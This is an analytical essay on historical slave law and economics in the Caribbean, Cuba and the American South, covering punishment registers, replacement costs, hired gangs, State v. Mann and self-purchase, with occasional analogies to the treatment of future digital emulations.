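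Owners in the crown colonies had no assembly to defend their interests, but they could petition. In February 1827, proprietors and mortgagees from Demerara and Berbice asked the king to keep or restore owners' power to stop slaves from buying their freedom. The Privy Council ruled against them more than two years later.

### Evidence that owners could not disown

The best argument for the registers is the evidence they produced, rather than the fines. Before the 1820s, abolitionists relied heavily on travellers, missionaries and former residents, whom planters could dismiss as liars or fanatics. The returns came from the owners and managers themselves, on oath. Stanley told the Commons that these facts alone had "fully justified" appointing Protectors. He argued that if managers admitted to nearly 200,000 lashes a year where officials were checking, MPs should worry about the colonies where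 nobody was checking.

The *Reporter* had similarly argued in 1829 that slavery in Berbice was no different from slavery in the other West Indian colonies, except that Berbice had yielded "those details which are carefully withheld from us" elsewhere. This was partly a guess, since nobody could compare Berbice with colonies that kept no returns. But it put the assemblies in an awkward position, because to refute it they would have to publish their own figures.

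It is hard to say how much the returns contributed to the abolition act that Parliament passed later in 1833. Stanley stressed public and religious feeling, which he said no minister could disregard, and a huge slave revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831 had frightened both sides. The records survive, and in The Junto's *Q&A with Randy M. Browne* (2018), Browne, a historian of Berbice, ranks the papers of the Fiscals and Protectors among the richest sources on Atlantic slavery.

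The information had this effect because governors had to forward the Protectors' reports to London, where ministers could quote them in Parliament and abolitionists could print them. If they had stayed in New Amsterdam, only the Protector and a few planters would have read them. A regulator of emulations that kept its audits confidential, perhaps to protect the hosts' trade secrets, would lose the one benefit of inspection that the British evidence strongly supports.

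## Owners' self-interest, managers and hired slaves

Owners who objected to Protectors and punishment registers could argue that slaves already had a better safeguard, since no sensible man ruins his own property. Virginia's assembly had written this idea into law in 1669, when it declared that a master who killed a slave while punishing him for resistance had committed no felony, because it would not presume that malice could make a man destroy his own estate.

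Slaves were expensive, and an owner lost his money when one died, so self-interest gave him some reason to keep them alive. The strength of that reason depended on the price of a replacement, and it applied only to people who would have to pay for one.

### When it paid to work people to death

In an invented example, a mildly treated worker yields 20 a year after food and other running costs, and lasts 20 years. A harshly treated worker yields 30 a year and lasts 7 years. Each costs P to replace. Ignoring interest, the owner's yearly profit per worker is 20 − P/20 under mild treatment and 30 − P/7 under harsh treatment. The two profits are equal when P × (1/7 − 1/20) = 10, or P is about 108.

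| Replacement cost P | Yearly profit, mild | Yearly profit, harsh |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.5 | 22.9 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 15.7 |
| 150 | 12.5 | 8.6 |
| 200 | 10.0 | 1.4 |

When a slave costs less than 108, an owner who cares only about money works people to death and buys more. Interest makes this slightly more attractive, because the harsh owner gets his money sooner. The dividing line rises to about 114 at 10 per cent a year and to about 139 at 20 per cent. The price of the crop matters more, because doubling the price of sugar doubles both yields and the dividing line.

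The slave trade kept P down because a planter who bought a twenty-year-old man from a ship paid for his capture, his transport and the trader's profit, but not for twenty years of food and care. By the late eighteenth century this advantage was shrinking. Radburn and Roberts, in *Gold versus Life* (2019), report that the real price of newly imported slaves in the British Caribbean rose by 140 per cent between 1780 and 1807, while the price of sugar rose by 40 per cent. If P had been 80 in 1780, harsh treatment would have been more profitable. By 1807 P would have risen to 192, above the dividing line of about 151, and mild treatment would have become more profitable.

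Planters responded roughly as the model predicts. As slave prices rose, they spent more on food, housing and medical care, according to History in Focus, a history website.

The United States banned slave imports from 1808. Owners could then get new workers only from births or from one another, which gave them a strong reason to keep mothers and infants alive. The enslaved population grew quickly, but the ban can't be the whole explanation, because births had exceeded deaths in Virginia and Maryland for most of the previous century, while imports continued. On Louisiana's sugar plantations, deaths exceeded births even after the ban.

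Even a high P gives an owner reason to protect only a slave's capacity to work. It gives him no reason to avoid pain that leaves no injury, such as nights in the stocks, or to feed someone too old to be useful, whose death saves him money. A high price for slaves can also harm a family by making the children more tempting to sell. And owners did not always weigh their financial losses. Nicolas Lejeune burned two women, Zabeth and Marie-Rose, in 1788, although they belonged to his own family's estate.

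### Pain, effort and care

The model assumes that harsh treatment gets more work out of people. Whether it does depends on the job, as Fenoaltea argued in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984). He distinguished work that depends mainly on effort, such as digging, from work that depends mainly on care, such as pruning a vine.

Threats of pain are effective at making people work hard. A driver can see who has stopped digging, and fear or anger can make people physically stronger. But the same agitation makes it harder to concentrate, and a resentful worker with a pruning knife can do expensive damage that nobody notices for months. Giving the worker a reason to do the job well, such as money, better living conditions or a prospect of freedom, would often be cheaper than paying someone to watch every cut.

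Fenoaltea estimated how much damage a worker could do. In the American South in 1860, the easily damaged property on farms, such as tools, animals and buildings, came to about $200 per slave, or an eighth of the price of a prime field hand. A Roman slave who had cost about 2,000 sesterces could tend about three acres of vines, which had cost around 10,000 to establish. A landowner who terrorised his vine-dresser therefore risked several times the man's price. Work was similarly divided at the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, where forced workers carried and ground the ore but the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free.

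The economist John Moes had argued that rewards should motivate slaves better than pain, even on a plantation. A slave who is buying his own freedom has a strong reason to work hard, so an owner could profit by letting him do it. Fenoaltea rechecked the evidence and found that Moes's two examples of such planters were almost certainly the same man, John McDonogh of New Orleans. McDonogh's slaves were skilled builders, and he seems to have acted more out of charity than for profit, since he turned down $5,000 for one whom he was letting buy himself for $600.

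Other evidence is harder for Fenoaltea to explain. Columella, the Roman agricultural writer he relies on for the cost of vines, also reported that landowners often worked their vineyards with chained slaves. Matilda, the cook in Georgetown, did work that needed care and goodwill, yet she said her master beat her over a late dinner. Scheidel (2005) compares societies including Greece and Rome and argues that the success of slavery also depended on incentives, social values and the kinds of commitment people could make. Fenoaltea's distinction probably describes a real tendency, but a weak one where custom allowed any owner to hit any slave.

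An emulated translator would do careful work, so on this account her owner should prefer rewards. But the owner would choose the rewards, and would have no financial reason to continue them once they stopped raising her output. The economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan disagree about how such slaves would live.

### The marquis and his manager

Many Caribbean owners lived in Europe and had managers run their estates. According to Hanson's *The Future of Slavery*, a short review of the economic literature, this often shortened the planning horizon, because a local manager's incentives depended more on immediate production. In the model, a manager who expects to leave after five years can take credit for the larger crops and leave before the workers die in the seventh year.

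Bookkeeping could make it easier for managers to overwork slaves. Radburn and Roberts find that planters treated slave purchases as additions to capital, not running costs. A manager who overworked slaves and then asked for replacements could report a good crop, while the accounts recorded the cost of replacing those who died elsewhere, as an investment.

Not every manager fits this description. Forster's *A Sugar Plantation on Saint-Domingue in the Eighteenth-Century* follows some thirty years of letters between the marquis de La Rochefoucauld-Bayers, in Paris, and Nicolas-Claude Provenchère, who managed two adjoining plantations that the marquis's wife and her sister had inherited. In this case, the owner pressed for quick profits. After a good year in 1764, he calculated that five more like it would let him buy an estate in France before the next war. He told Provenchère that time was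 "dear and precious" and that he should make as much sugar as he could without exhausting the land. He wanted yearly figures for births, deaths and purchases, but said there was no need to list names. He also asked why Provenchère was importing flour and rice when the slaves could grow their own food.

From 1768 to 1775, Provenchère recorded 108 deaths and 52 births. The number of slaves fell from 449 in 1768 to 359 in 1781, partly because the American war cut off new supplies. Provenchère built a hospital, hired a surgeon and had 115 people inoculated against smallpox. After the war he bought 63 slaves in three years without full permission, while the marquis tried to slow him down. Yet when a runaway stabbed and killed a driver who had come to seize him, Provenchère resolved to keep the man in irons for life and in the stocks every night.

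Replacing a slave was expensive. Island Luminous, an online history of Haiti, gives the price of an African man as 2,000 livres in the 1770s, and by the 1780s Provenchère was paying up to 2,500. The plantations then cleared about 64,000 livres a year, or roughly 165 per slave, counting children and the old. A new man therefore cost 12 to 15 years of the average slave's net revenue. This gave the marquis a strong financial reason to keep people alive, yet they kept dying, and Provenchère eventually admitted that he did not know why. An owner's self-interest does little to prevent deaths when nobody knows the cause, or when nobody can remove it without making less sugar. Registers like those the crown ordered in 1784 would not have helped either, since the marquis already had the figures.

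### Hiring other people's slaves

Planters spared their own slaves, without giving up any sugar, by hiring slaves from other owners. A "jobbing gang" was a group of slaves, typically about forty, whose owner rented them out to plantations. Radburn and Roberts estimate that by the late eighteenth century about a tenth of the enslaved people in the British Caribbean were in such gangs.

Hired gangs mainly dug the holes for sugar cane. At a hundred holes a day, each person moved about eleven tons of soil with a hoe. Planters knew how dangerous this work was. In 1783 the manager of Parham, a plantation in Antigua, explained that losing one good slave would cost far more than paying a gang to dig many acres. Simon Taylor, who ran the Golden Grove estate in Jamaica for an absent owner, had a hired gang dig nearly half of its 114 acres of hard clay because the estate's own people could not do it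 without "hurting them". Some planters presented hiring gangs for this work as proof of their humanity.

Up to a point, the planters acted as the argument from self-interest predicts. They protected their valuable property by giving the worst work to people in whom they had no investment.

Gang owners, or "jobbers", had money invested in their slaves, and some let them dig shallow holes to save their strength. Most jobbers were overseers, doctors or other men without large estates. But hiring out a gang was very profitable. A gang cost about twice as much to hire as the same number of slaves hired individually, and one planter thought a jobber earned back the price of his slaves in three or four years. James Blaw, a doctor in Jamaica, lost more than 20 people in six or seven years while building up a gang of 49. He was making about £650 a year from it in the 1770s, and sold it in 1776 for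 £3,071. The higher hiring price probably included some compensation for the damage the work did to the slaves, but that money went to Blaw. Some slaves ran away when they heard that a jobber was about to buy them.

Hiring also created conflicts of interest for managers. John Kelly, the overseer at Golden Grove, had 140 slaves of his own and made nearly £1,500 a year by hiring them out. He later took charge of the nearby Duckenfield estate. By one account, renting his new gang to the estate earned him twice as much as its owners made.

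The replacement-cost model shows why hiring is hard to regulate by price. Someone who hires a worker for a year gains 10 by driving her hard. If P is 200, that year costs her owner about 19 in lost working life (200/7 − 200/20). The owner could add 19 to the rent, but the hirer would then be paying the same however he treated her, and would still gain 10 by driving her hard. To change his behaviour, the owner would have to charge him according to how he treated her, which would require a reliable way of finding out.

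### Good fathers for the length of a lease

Article 54 of the Code Noir dealt with this problem in French law by instructing leaseholders to govern slaves like good fathers of a family. The phrase is less tender than it sounds, because it comes from Roman law, where it described the care a prudent man takes of property. French lawyers also applied it to leased fields and buildings.

In Hurlus's text, the same article also limited what a leaseholder owed. At the end of his term, he did not have to pay for slaves who had died, or had lost value through illness, old age or otherwise, "without their fault", meaning the fault of those in charge. This was fair to a leaseholder whose slaves had died in an epidemic. But overwork and hunger often kill through disease, and the article did not say who had to prove the cause of a death. Other slaves knew best how a dead man had been worked and fed, and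 their statements were not evidence. An owner in Paris would therefore have struggled to show that a fever was the leaseholder's fault.

The leaseholder also had to hand over any children born during his term. Under article 49, a leaseholder whom a court had put in charge of a bankrupt's plantation could not count newborn children among his profits. These rules stopped leaseholders from keeping the owner's property. But a leaseholder lost a woman's labour while she was pregnant or nursing, fed the child, and got nothing in return, whereas an owner had some financial interest in whether the baby lived.

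### The shooting of Lydia

The most famous American case about a hired slave, *State v. Mann*, came from Chowan County, North Carolina. Greene recovered the facts from local archives for *State v. Mann Exhumed* (2009), and gives a fuller account of the woman at the centre of the case in AAIHS's *State v. Mann*.

Lydia was sixteen in November 1822, when her owner, a farmer named Thomas Jones, died without a will. His widow died two years later, and the heirs divided the estate. Lydia and a boy named Jerry went to a daughter, Elizabeth, who was about fifteen. The estate sold Jerry to make the shares equal.

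Elizabeth's guardian was her brother-in-law, Josiah Small, and part of his job was to earn money from her property. Slaves for hire went to public auction in the county every 1 January. The highest bidder got a person for a year and promised to provide food, lodging and clothes. Small hired Lydia out in this way from 1825. His accounts for 1827 include payments for a midwife and a coffin, from which Greene concludes that Lydia had a baby who died. Small still hired her out at a market rate that year.

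John Mann, an elderly sea captain in Edenton, hired Lydia in 1828 because he could not afford to buy a slave. He was a recent widower with four children and had been in prison for debt. Lydia still worked for him on Sunday, 1 March 1829, when he began to punish her for an offence described in the court record as small. She ran. He called to one of his daughters for his gun and ordered Lydia to stop. When she did not, he shot and wounded her.

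Small persuaded the district's prosecutor to charge Mann with assault and battery. Judge Daniel told the jury to convict if the punishment was cruel and out of proportion to the offence, because Mann had only a "special property" in Lydia, meaning a temporary right to possess and use her. The twelve jurors, all slave owners, found Mann guilty, and the court fined him five dollars.

### "For the time being, the owner"

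Mann appealed, and the state's supreme court cleared him. Thomas Ruffin's opinion in *State v. Mann* first deals with the difference between owning and hiring. An earlier case had settled that a stranger who beat someone else's slave could face criminal charges. Ruffin reasoned that a hirer was not a stranger, because he had bought the slave's services for a year and needed the same powers as an owner to get them. Towards everyone except the actual owner, he was "for the time being, the owner".

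That was almost enough to decide the appeal, but Ruffin went on to ask whether an owner could commit a criminal battery on his own slave. Nobody in the state had ever been prosecuted for it, which he took as evidence of how much power the community thought owners needed. The attorney-general had compared masters to parents and teachers, who may use only moderate force. Ruffin rejected the comparison because a parent governs a child for the child's own good and prepares him to be free, whereas in slavery "the end is the profit of the master, his security and the public safety". He argued that no moral argument could persuade a person to work for life for somebody else's benefit, so only force was left. "The power of the master must be absolute", he wrote, to make the slave's submission perfect. If courts began to weigh each punishment, slaves would learn that they could appeal against their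 masters.

Ruffin said he felt the harshness of this, and that as a moral principle everyone must reject it. He also left the legislature free to forbid particular acts, and said judges would enforce such laws. Ten years later, in *State v. Hoover*, he held that owners must not kill their slaves. 児玉 (Kodama)'s *19世紀前半のノースカロライナ州に見る奴隷所有者の権利* examines this change of position.

Ruffin's claim that slavery required absolute power is overstated. Slavery continued in South Carolina, which fined owners for cruelty, and it lasted for years in British colonies that capped the number of lashes. But those limits often failed in practice, and Ruffin was more honest than most lawmakers about what made people work. Abolitionists made good use of his opinion, and Harriet Beecher Stowe built her 1856 novel *Dred* around it.

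Ruffin's reasoning is weakest on self-interest. He thought courts had less and less need to intervene, partly because of "that all-powerful motive, the private interest of the owner". But Mann, who shot Lydia, did not own her and would not have lost her price if she had died. Small, who represented the owner's interest, had gone to the criminal courts to defend it. The twelve slave owners on the jury understood the difference between Mann's position and their own, and Ruffin's rule removed that difference from the criminal law.

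### What Elizabeth Jones could claim

Ruffin left one remedy in place. Under the law of bailment, which covers goods that one person holds for another, Elizabeth Jones could still sue Mann for an injury that permanently reduced Lydia's value, just as a horse's owner could sue a renter who lamed it.

The claim for damages belonged to Elizabeth, and it depended on how much the injury lowered Lydia's price. A wound that healed well might have been worth nothing in damages, however much it hurt. Small's accounts for 1829 list no medical expenses, and Greene thinks Small wanted public vindication more than damages. Small may also have known that it was hardly worth suing a man who had already been imprisoned for debt. The people most likely to rent slaves because they could not afford to buy them were also the least able to pay damages for injuring them.

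Someone who leased an emulation would be in much the same position as Mann. But Lydia had only one body, so a serious injury to it cost Elizabeth money. If the owner kept a stored copy of the emulation, a lessee could torment the running copy for a year and then delete it, and the owner would have no loss to sue over.

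## What the codes changed in survival, routes to freedom and abolition

Court cases and punishment books show how particular rules worked on particular estates. To find out whether a code helped slaves in general live longer or get free more often, historians have used population registers, height measurements, and the contracts by which slaves bought their freedom.

### Deaths under the Code Noir

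While the Code Noir was in force, about half of the Africans who landed in Saint-Domingue died within three to five years, according to Wood. If the risk was the same every year, between 13 and 21 per cent of those still alive died each year.

New arrivals died much faster than other slaves. On the two plantations that Provenchère managed, about 3 per cent of all slaves died each year between 1768 and 1775, about twice as many as were born.

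In the American South, the enslaved population grew quickly under laws that entitled slaves to less. South Carolina law did not specify how much food slaves must receive, and it allowed a 15-hour workday. The economist Gerald Friedman contrasts the United States with the British West Indies in a comment printed with Higman's *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century* (1986). By 1807, the Black population of the United States, slave and free, was more than three times the number of Africans ever brought there. The British West Indies had imported an estimated 1.7 million Africans, but fewer than 800,000 slaves lived there in 1810.

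Sugar accounts for much of this difference. After 1807, Barbados was the only major British sugar colony with more slave births than deaths, but births generally exceeded deaths in the small colonies that grew no sugar. Deaths exceeded births on Louisiana's sugar plantations, even though the same American law governed nearby cotton farms. The slave trade also kept births low in the Caribbean, because in its last decades the ships carried 150 to 180 males for every 100 females.

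Food probably mattered as well. Slaves in the Bahamas and Bermuda, which grew no sugar, were about as tall as slaves in the United States, while those in the sugar colonies were shorter. A Bahamas law of 1824 required owners to give everyone over ten a peck of corn a week, or about 3,300 calories a day, plus land for a garden. The corn ration alone was roughly 50% more than the Code Noir's ration. The law came too late to explain the heights, but owners may already have been giving that much where food was cheap to grow.

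These comparisons don't rule out that the French ration saved lives, since a sugar colony without it might have been even deadlier. But it probably saved few, because officials hardly ever enforced it.

### Population and height under British amelioration

British amelioration is a better test, because owners had to register their slaves from the 1810s and officials tried harder to enforce the laws. The first results look bad, since Higman's figures show the slave population falling nearly everywhere after the slave trade ended in 1807.

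| Colonies | Slaves, 1810 | Slaves, 1820 | Slaves, 1830 | Change, 1810–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old sugar colonies, such as Barbados and Antigua | 156,150 | 151,700 | 150,870 | −3% |
| Jamaica | 347,000 | 342,380 | 319,000 | −8% |
| New sugar colonies, such as Trinidad, Demerara and Berbice | 246,400 | 222,200 | 199,250 | −19% |
| Colonies without sugar, such as the Bahamas | 15,800 | 16,960 | 15,480 | −2% |

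The new sugar colonies included every Caribbean crown colony where London installed a Protector of Slaves, and four colonies that had their own assemblies. They lost about 10 per cent of their slaves in each decade, so the Protectors made no visible difference to the total.

The total is a poor measure of treatment, however. Once the slave ships stopped coming, the Africans already in the colonies grew older and no new arrivals replaced those who died. In Demerara-Essequibo, slaves over 50 rose from 4.3 per cent of the population in 1817 to 14.1 per cent in 1832. An ageing population has more deaths and fewer births even if its treatment does not get worse.

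Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, dealt with this problem by separating Africans from slaves born on the island. Jamaica's registers began with a full census in 1817 and recorded births, deaths, sales and escapes every third year until 1832. Deaths exceeded births by a widening margin, and some historians had taken this as a sign of worsening conditions. Ward found that the deficit came mainly from the ageing of the last African-born slaves. By the late 1820s the island-born population was replacing itself, and infants and young children were surviving much more often than before.

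Height offers a separate check, because adults who ate badly or were often ill as children tend to be shorter. *The amelioration of British West Indian slavery* (Ward, 2018) uses the recorded heights of runaways and former slaves held in Jamaican workhouses between 1788 and 1838. Adults born in Jamaica became taller over the period and gained a growing height advantage over those born in Africa. The people in this sample were not typical slaves, since all were in detention and a disproportionate number came from towns, where food and work were different. Their ages were also often uncertain. Ward checked the result against estate records and measurements from the eastern Caribbean, and concluded that slaveholders had deliberately improved conditions.

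But it is hard to credit London's 1823 policy with this. The youngest adults in the workhouses in 1838 were about five years old when that policy began, and most of the others had finished growing. Jamaica also never had an independent Protector. The timing fits the replacement-cost model better, since slaves became expensive before 1807 and nobody could legally import more afterwards. Browne told The Junto that the amelioration campaign was largely a response to the high death rate. Owners and legislators were thus reacting to the same shortage, so the effects of their actions are hard to separate.

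Improvement did not reach every colony. Early nineteenth-century records show that slaves born in Trinidad grew taller than their African-born parents, while those born in what is now Guyana were shorter. High slave prices alone did not protect people. *The Heights of Slaves in Trinidad* (Friedman 2016) reports that a field hand there cost 64 per cent more than one in Jamaica, but that output per slave was 70 per cent higher. In the replacement-cost model, these differences nearly cancel out, so an owner in Trinidad had no more reason than one in Jamaica to spare his workers.

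### Tannenbaum and his critics

Even if British owners improved conditions mainly for their own reasons, the law might have mattered more elsewhere. Frank Tannenbaum made the best-known argument for this in his 1946 book *Slave and Citizen*. He argued that under Spanish and Portuguese law, which descended from Roman law, slavery was contrary to nature and the slave had a "moral personality". Slaves could marry and receive the sacraments, and judges were supposed to favour freedom. English colonists inherited no comparable law of slavery, so their planters wrote one that made slaves chattels. Tannenbaum thought this difference showed most clearly in how often slaves became free, and that it shaped race relations after abolition.

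Critics attacked nearly every part of this argument. The anthropologist Sidney Mintz pointed out that England did have a precedent in villeinage, its form of serfdom. He thought it mattered more that Spain governed its colonies closely while England left its planters largely to themselves. Marvin Harris, another anthropologist, dismissed the statutes altogether, because "in the lowlands, sugar was king". He attributed Latin America's large free Black populations to a shortage of European settlers, which left jobs as soldiers and artisans for others to fill.

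By the 1970s, many historians agreed that sugar plantations were much the same whichever country governed them. The survival figures support this view, since the slave population grew fastest in the United States, where Tannenbaum thought the law was harshest.

In 2004, the historian Alejandro de la Fuente defended a narrower version of Tannenbaum's argument. He accepted that Spanish law never effectively protected slaves from abuse, but argued that some slaves used it to make claims, and that by doing so they gave abstract rights practical meaning. Cuba was a good place to test this because large-scale sugar production arrived there only in the late eighteenth century, after more than two hundred years of slavery in towns and on small farms.

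Havana's courts sometimes ruled for slaves. Of 24 appeals about slaves' freedom between 1668 and 1698, owners brought 14 against judgments that had favoured the slave. In 1693 an African slave named Domingo Fernandez took his own case to the high court in Santo Domingo. Slaves could challenge a judge they suspected of favouring the owner and could call other slaves as witnesses, neither of which the Code Noir allowed against a master. We can't tell from these records how often slaves won, because a slave whom the first official turned away usually left no record.

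De la Fuente also asked why planters would have fought so hard against the Spanish instruction of 1789 if nobody expected to enforce it. This is a good point against Harris, but it proves less than it seems to. The planters said they feared that news of the rules would start a revolt, and that fear makes sense even if no inspector ever came.

Louisiana comes closer to an experiment, since the government changed while many of the planters stayed. Under French rule, owners needed official permission to free a slave. Free people made up about 3.5 per cent of the Black population when Spain took over and 12 per cent four decades later. Spanish courts at least sometimes enforced enslaved people's right to buy their freedom. Other things changed too. Many of those freed were the children of white men, but such children had also existed under the French.

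After the American purchase, Louisiana's planters could write their own slave law for the first time. Their 1806 code was, according to Palmer in *The Strange Science of Codifying Slavery*, the most detailed and repressive the territory had ever had. It took about two years to remove or sharply restrict slaves' rights to buy their freedom, own property and seek help against cruel masters.

De la Fuente and Ariela Gross later compared Cuba, Virginia and Louisiana in *Becoming Free, Becoming Black* (2020). They argue that the systems differed in how easily people could become free and how free people of colour could live afterwards, not in whether they saw slaves as people. Even Virginia's courts could free a slave. In 1808 Nanny Pegee sued on the ground that she had Indian ancestry, and a jury awarded her freedom and £200. In Cuba, free people made up 38 per cent of the Black and mixed-race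 population in 1792, and they could lend money, stand as godparents and explain the law to relatives who were still slaves.

Tannenbaum's thesis seems to hold up best as a claim that law affected slaves' chances of gaining freedom more than their chances of survival. Survival depended largely on crops and disease.

### Taking slaves away from cruel owners

Roman law could remove a slave from an owner who mistreated him. In the second century AD, several slaves of Julius Sabinus fled to a statue of the emperor in southern Spain. Emperor Antoninus Pius told the governor to investigate and, if Sabinus had treated them more harshly than was fair, to sell them on terms that would keep them from returning to him. Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century law textbook, preserves the ruling. The *Siete Partidas* later gave Castilian judges a similar power over owners who starved or savagely beat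 their slaves.

Under both laws the owner received the sale price. Edward Stanley complained of a similar rule in Jamaica, and it does seem wrong to pay a torturer for his victim. But because the owner was paid, a judge could order a sale without ruining a neighbour, and the slave did not have to go home with the person he had accused. The next owner might be no better, a danger that Klaas's remedy in Berbice avoided by letting him choose his new owner.

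The other Roman provision dealt with the abandonment of sick slaves. Some owners left them on an island in the Tiber, at the temple of the healing god Aesculapius, to avoid the cost of treating them. According to the biographer Suetonius, the emperor Claudius declared that such slaves were free and would not return to their masters if they recovered. An owner who killed a sick slave to avoid this was guilty of murder.

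Claudius's edict gave owners a reason to care for slaves who were likely to recover, but not for those who would never work again and would still need someone to feed them if freed. The Code Noir instead sent abandoned slaves to the hospital and charged the owners for their upkeep. The Bahamas legislature worried about owners who disguised abandonment as generosity, so its 1824 law voided the freeing of slaves too old or infirm to work.

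A forced sale separated a mistreated slave from the owner because the slave could not be copied. A court that ordered the sale of a mistreated emulation would also have to find every stored file and running copy, or the owner could go on mistreating one he had kept.

### Buying freedom by instalments

Coartación did not require a slave to prove cruelty. By this practice a slave and an owner fixed a price for the slave's freedom, which the slave then paid in instalments. The earliest known Cuban case dates from 1597. A slave who had made the first payment was called a *coartado*, or *coartada* if a woman. The price was binding on later owners too. In 1813 María del Carmen, who had already had four owners, went to another with her price fixed at 350 pesos, as Varella and Barcia (2020) report in *An Institution for the Advancement of Slaves into Freedmen?*

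Part-payment could also buy part of a slave's time. In 1690 a young woman in Havana named Juana had paid 150 of the 300 pesos she and her owner had agreed on for her freedom. Her contract required any buyer to allow her half her own time and to free her when she paid the rest. She was still legally a slave, but she had something close to a claim-right, since she could insist on her freedom even if her owner changed his mind.

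Coartación long rested mostly on custom. In 1842, Cuba's captain-general issued rules that required owners to accept a first payment of 50 pesos or more. If owner and slave could not agree on a price, the owner chose one appraiser, an official called the síndico chose another for the slave, and a court appointed a third to settle any disagreement. A coartado who wanted another owner could ask for a sale. If the slave had no good reason for wanting to leave, the owner could add the sales tax and legal fees to the price. A coartada's children did not share her fixed price.

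*El canal administrativo de los conflictos entre esclavos y amos* (Varella 2011) describes a case from the 1860s that shows how much depended on the appraisal. Valentina was 24 and belonged to Miguel Vieta, a Havana dentist who hired out several slaves. He had paid 600 pesos for her, and she earned him 17 pesos a month. When she offered the síndico 50 pesos to begin coartación, Vieta demanded a price of 1,300. The appraisers settled on 950, which left her owing 900, and Vieta wanted to raise her monthly payment to 28.5 pesos.

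In her complaint, Valentina assumed a rent of one real a day for each 100 pesos still owing. With 24 working days in a month and eight reales to the peso, this came to 3 per cent of the debt every month. She said the best female day labourers earned six reales a day, or 18 pesos a month. The table shows what someone on that wage could have saved if she never missed a day and spent nothing on herself.

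| Price | Owed after paying 50 pesos | Monthly rent | Left for savings | Time to freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950, the first appraisal | 900 | 27 | None, and 9 short | Never |
| 650, a later appraisal | 600 | 18 | None | Never |
| 600, what Vieta had paid | 550 | 16.5 | 1.5 at first | 7 years |
| 350, María del Carmen's price | 300 | 9 | 9 at first | 2 years |

A high appraisal raised both the price of a slave's freedom and the rent she had to pay while saving for it. Even the best-paid worker, if appraised above 650 pesos, could not have bought her freedom without help from relatives, a loan or a lottery win, all of which slaves did use.

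After Valentina gave up her first attempt, it emerged that Vieta had bribed both appraisers, including the one who was supposed to represent her, a clerk in the síndico's own office. A second síndico had the agreement annulled, and a new appraisal set the price at 650 pesos. She rejected that too and sued. By then a doctor had certified that she had tuberculosis, and a judge ordered her freedom at a price of 50 pesos. The dispute lasted two years, and for part of that time officials kept her in a public depot that could hire out her labour.

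The síndicos were unpaid, and many came from the same class as the owners. Richard Madden, who represented Britain in Havana in the late 1830s, described the typical síndico as a planter and the accused owner as his neighbour. Varella judges that officials and owners undermined coartación so thoroughly that it no longer served to free people. Owners also succeeded in restricting coartados' right to move to a new owner, which increasingly required permission.

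Slaves still tried to gain their freedom. Coartados accounted for about 13 per cent of the Cuban slaves sold between 1790 and 1880, although only some finished paying for their freedom. *Affective Debts* (2017) examines thirty freedom suits from eastern Cuba in which slaves also tried to have an owner's spoken promise of freedom treated as a contract. They argued that the owner owed them freedom as deferred wages for years of loyal service.

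### Whether a way out did more than a ration

For slaves who could use them, routes to freedom seem to have helped more than minimum welfare standards. Enforcing a ration meant checking what an owner did every week, usually on an estate where he controlled the witnesses. Coartación left a dated payment and a notary's record, and the slave had good reason to keep both. Gaining freedom also ended the owner's power completely, whereas a slave who won a complaint about food might have to complain again the next month.

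The right to find another owner could help even slaves who never bought their freedom. An owner who expected a skilled cook to leave had a reason to treat her better. Varella adds that the choice of owner often determined whether a slave could earn money at all, since only some owners let their slaves find paid work in town.

But most slaves could not use these rights. In mid-nineteenth-century Cuba, only about a fifth of slaves lived in towns, and most coartados came from this group. A cane cutter had little chance to earn wages or reach a síndico. Women, people born in Cuba and those with white relatives became free more often than African men. Strong slaves needed the ration least and were best able to save. A sick or elderly slave without family would have gained more from an enforced duty of care than from a right to buy freedom.

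Coartación also did little to restrain slavery as a whole. An owner who sold a slave her freedom could use the money to buy another slave. Cuba imported more Africans between 1790 and 1860 than in the previous two and a half centuries.

### Reform as a substitute for abolition

Any rule that made slavery more bearable, or look more respectable, might also have helped it last. There is some direct evidence of this from Britain. In May 1823 the MP Thomas Fowell Buxton asked the House of Commons to begin abolishing slavery by freeing all children born after a certain date. Canning persuaded MPs to adopt amelioration instead, which meant improving the conditions of enslaved people, with freedom to follow at an unspecified time. For years afterwards, ministers could answer abolitionists by saying reform was under way.

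But Buxton's plan was also slow. It would not have freed people who were already enslaved, so a child born into slavery in 1822 might have remained a slave into the 1880s. Amelioration delayed the start of abolition, but the act Parliament eventually passed covered everyone.

The Spanish empire offers weaker evidence that slave codes delayed abolition. Cuba had the best-developed right of self-purchase and did not fully end slavery until 1886, later than anywhere else in the Americas except Brazil. The chance of freedom plausibly discouraged revolt and gave some free families a stake in the system. But the mainland Spanish American republics had inherited the same legal tradition, and most had abolished slavery by the 1850s. Cuba's sugar profits and Spain's need to keep planters loyal explain the difference better than the law does.

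Cuban reformers also built on self-purchase. *The Promised Freedom Patronage and the Final Years of Coartacion* (Varella and Barcia, 2020) describes Manuel Castellanos y Mojarrieta's scheme to end slavery through coartación and municipal savings banks. Spain began abolishing slavery gradually in 1870 by freeing newborns and the elderly. In 1880 it formally ended slavery but made most of those still enslaved keep working for their former owners. Throughout this process, slaves used the courts and other official channels to get free faster than the government had intended.

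### Rumours of reform

Reform could also bring slavery down by raising expectations that owners refused to meet. In August 1791, three years after Lejeune's acquittal, delegates from plantations across northern Saint-Domingue met to plan a revolt. Someone read them a false report that the king had granted slaves three free days a week and abolished the whip, and that the colonists were refusing to obey.

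The leaders of the rising offered to send most of the rebels back to work in return for their own freedom and better treatment for the rest. The colonial assembly rejected the offer. In 1793, with Britain and Spain at war with France, the French commissioners needed the rebels as soldiers and proclaimed emancipation. The government in Paris extended it to the other colonies the next year.

The royal ordinances of the 1780s contributed to the Haitian Revolution because planters' resistance to them made the rumour believable. The revolution in France had also divided the colony's free population, and many recently arrived African captives were ready to fight. Wood, following Ghachem, also finds that both sides kept citing the Code Noir during the revolution. Abolition did not fully end the old rules. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who governed the colony by 1800, limited planters' brutality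 but forced free labourers to stay on the plantations.

Something similar happened in Demerara in 1823. Instructions to stop flogging women and to end whipping in the fields arrived from London in July. The governor and his council discussed them for weeks without announcing them. House servants overheard the talk, and many slaves concluded that the king had freed them and their owners were hiding it. On 18 August between 10,000 and 12,000 slaves rose on about sixty plantations. They mostly locked their managers in the stocks and killed only two or three white people. Soldiers and militia killed more than 200 slaves.

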